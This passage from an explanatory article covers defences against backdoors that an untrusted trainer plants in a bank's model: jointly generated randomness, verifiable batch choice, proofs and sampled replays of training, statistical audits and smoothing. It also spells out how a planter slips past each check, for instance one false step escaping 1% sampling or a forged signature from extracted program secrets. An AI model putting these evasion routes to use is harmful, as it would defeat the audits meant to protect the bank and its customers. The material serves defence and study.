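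Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the bank supplies the randomness, Snoogle proves that it sampled the numbers properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers jointly. Joint generation also protects Snoogle and the bank's customers from a dishonest bank employee, who could otherwise plant the same backdoor by supplying tampered numbers. In the simplest protocol, Snoogle commits to a secret string, the bank announces its own, and Snoogle then reveals the secret string. They combine the two strings bit by bit, and the result is random if either party was honest. The bank should treat a refusal to reveal as a failure, because a trainer who could restart at will could choose among many results.

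The random choices during training need the same protection. Training usually processes records in small batches, and a trainer who picks the batches has some control over the result. *zkUnlearner* (2025) studies trainers who choose batches to imitate the effect of different data, and proposes drawing the batches at random in a way the public can verify. A trainer with a million records and batches of a thousand would then have only a thousand batches to work with in each pass through the data.

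### What verification costs

Full proofs still require a lot of computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as usually too slow to be practical, and cites a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a model with two billion parameters could take more than three minutes.

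They propose a record of the training run that uses fewer resources, for checking research claims about training data. At each step, the trainer's machine stores short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data. A checker who has the initial state can confirm that each step starts where the previous one ended, and the system replays a random sample of the steps. In a test with a two-billion-parameter model, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

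Sampling gives much weaker protection against a planter who needs only one false step. If the system replays each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all of 500 false steps is below 1%, but the chance of missing a single false step is 99%. Replaying every step would catch it, but would take roughly as much compute as training again.

The fast version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy the program's code or imitate its behaviour. If Snoogle extracted the program's secrets, it could sign a false record, and the bank would face a key holder again. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs avoid this problem by assuming a cryptographically secure attestation method instead.

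*PoTS* (2025) takes a statistical approach. An auditor repeats training steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the trainer's. Even honest runs differ slightly, so the auditor sets the threshold from the variation among its own runs. This can expose heavy poisoning early, but a planter whose changes stay within ordinary variation will pass.

### When the trainer supplies the expertise

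All of this assumes the bank knows what it wants Snoogle to run. If Snoogle also designs the network and the training procedure, it can prove that it followed its own design. But a "consistency check" in that design on the last digits of each amount might really be a signature verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this situation much harder and leave it open.

Training data raise the same problem. A proof of training shows that Snoogle used a particular dataset, but the dataset may teach the model a trigger. If the bank's records are private, the bank can train the model jointly with Snoogle through secure two-party computation, which prevents Snoogle from seeing the records or departing from the procedure. Alam and Saalmann point out that secure computation still doesn't stop a participant from contributing false data.

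| Defence | What the bank must trust | What the guarantee covers | What a planter or key holder can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Its own fresh noise, and a limit on how far a trigger moves an input | Every model and every pair of nearby inputs | Larger triggers, corrupted neighbourhoods, and distant inputs with the same output |
| Local or global mitigation | Its own random draws, and the structure of the true data | Every sufficiently accurate model and every input | Data without the assumed structure, and any error the theorem permits |
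| Verified training | The proof system, the source of randomness, the data and the training procedure | Every efficient trainer | Poisoned data, a dishonest design, and weaknesses of honestly trained models |

The bank can combine these defences. Even an honestly trained model may change its decision after a tiny alteration to the input that anyone can find, and a proof of training does not prevent this. Smoothing needs only query access, so the bank can apply it to a verified model to limit the effect of such alterations.
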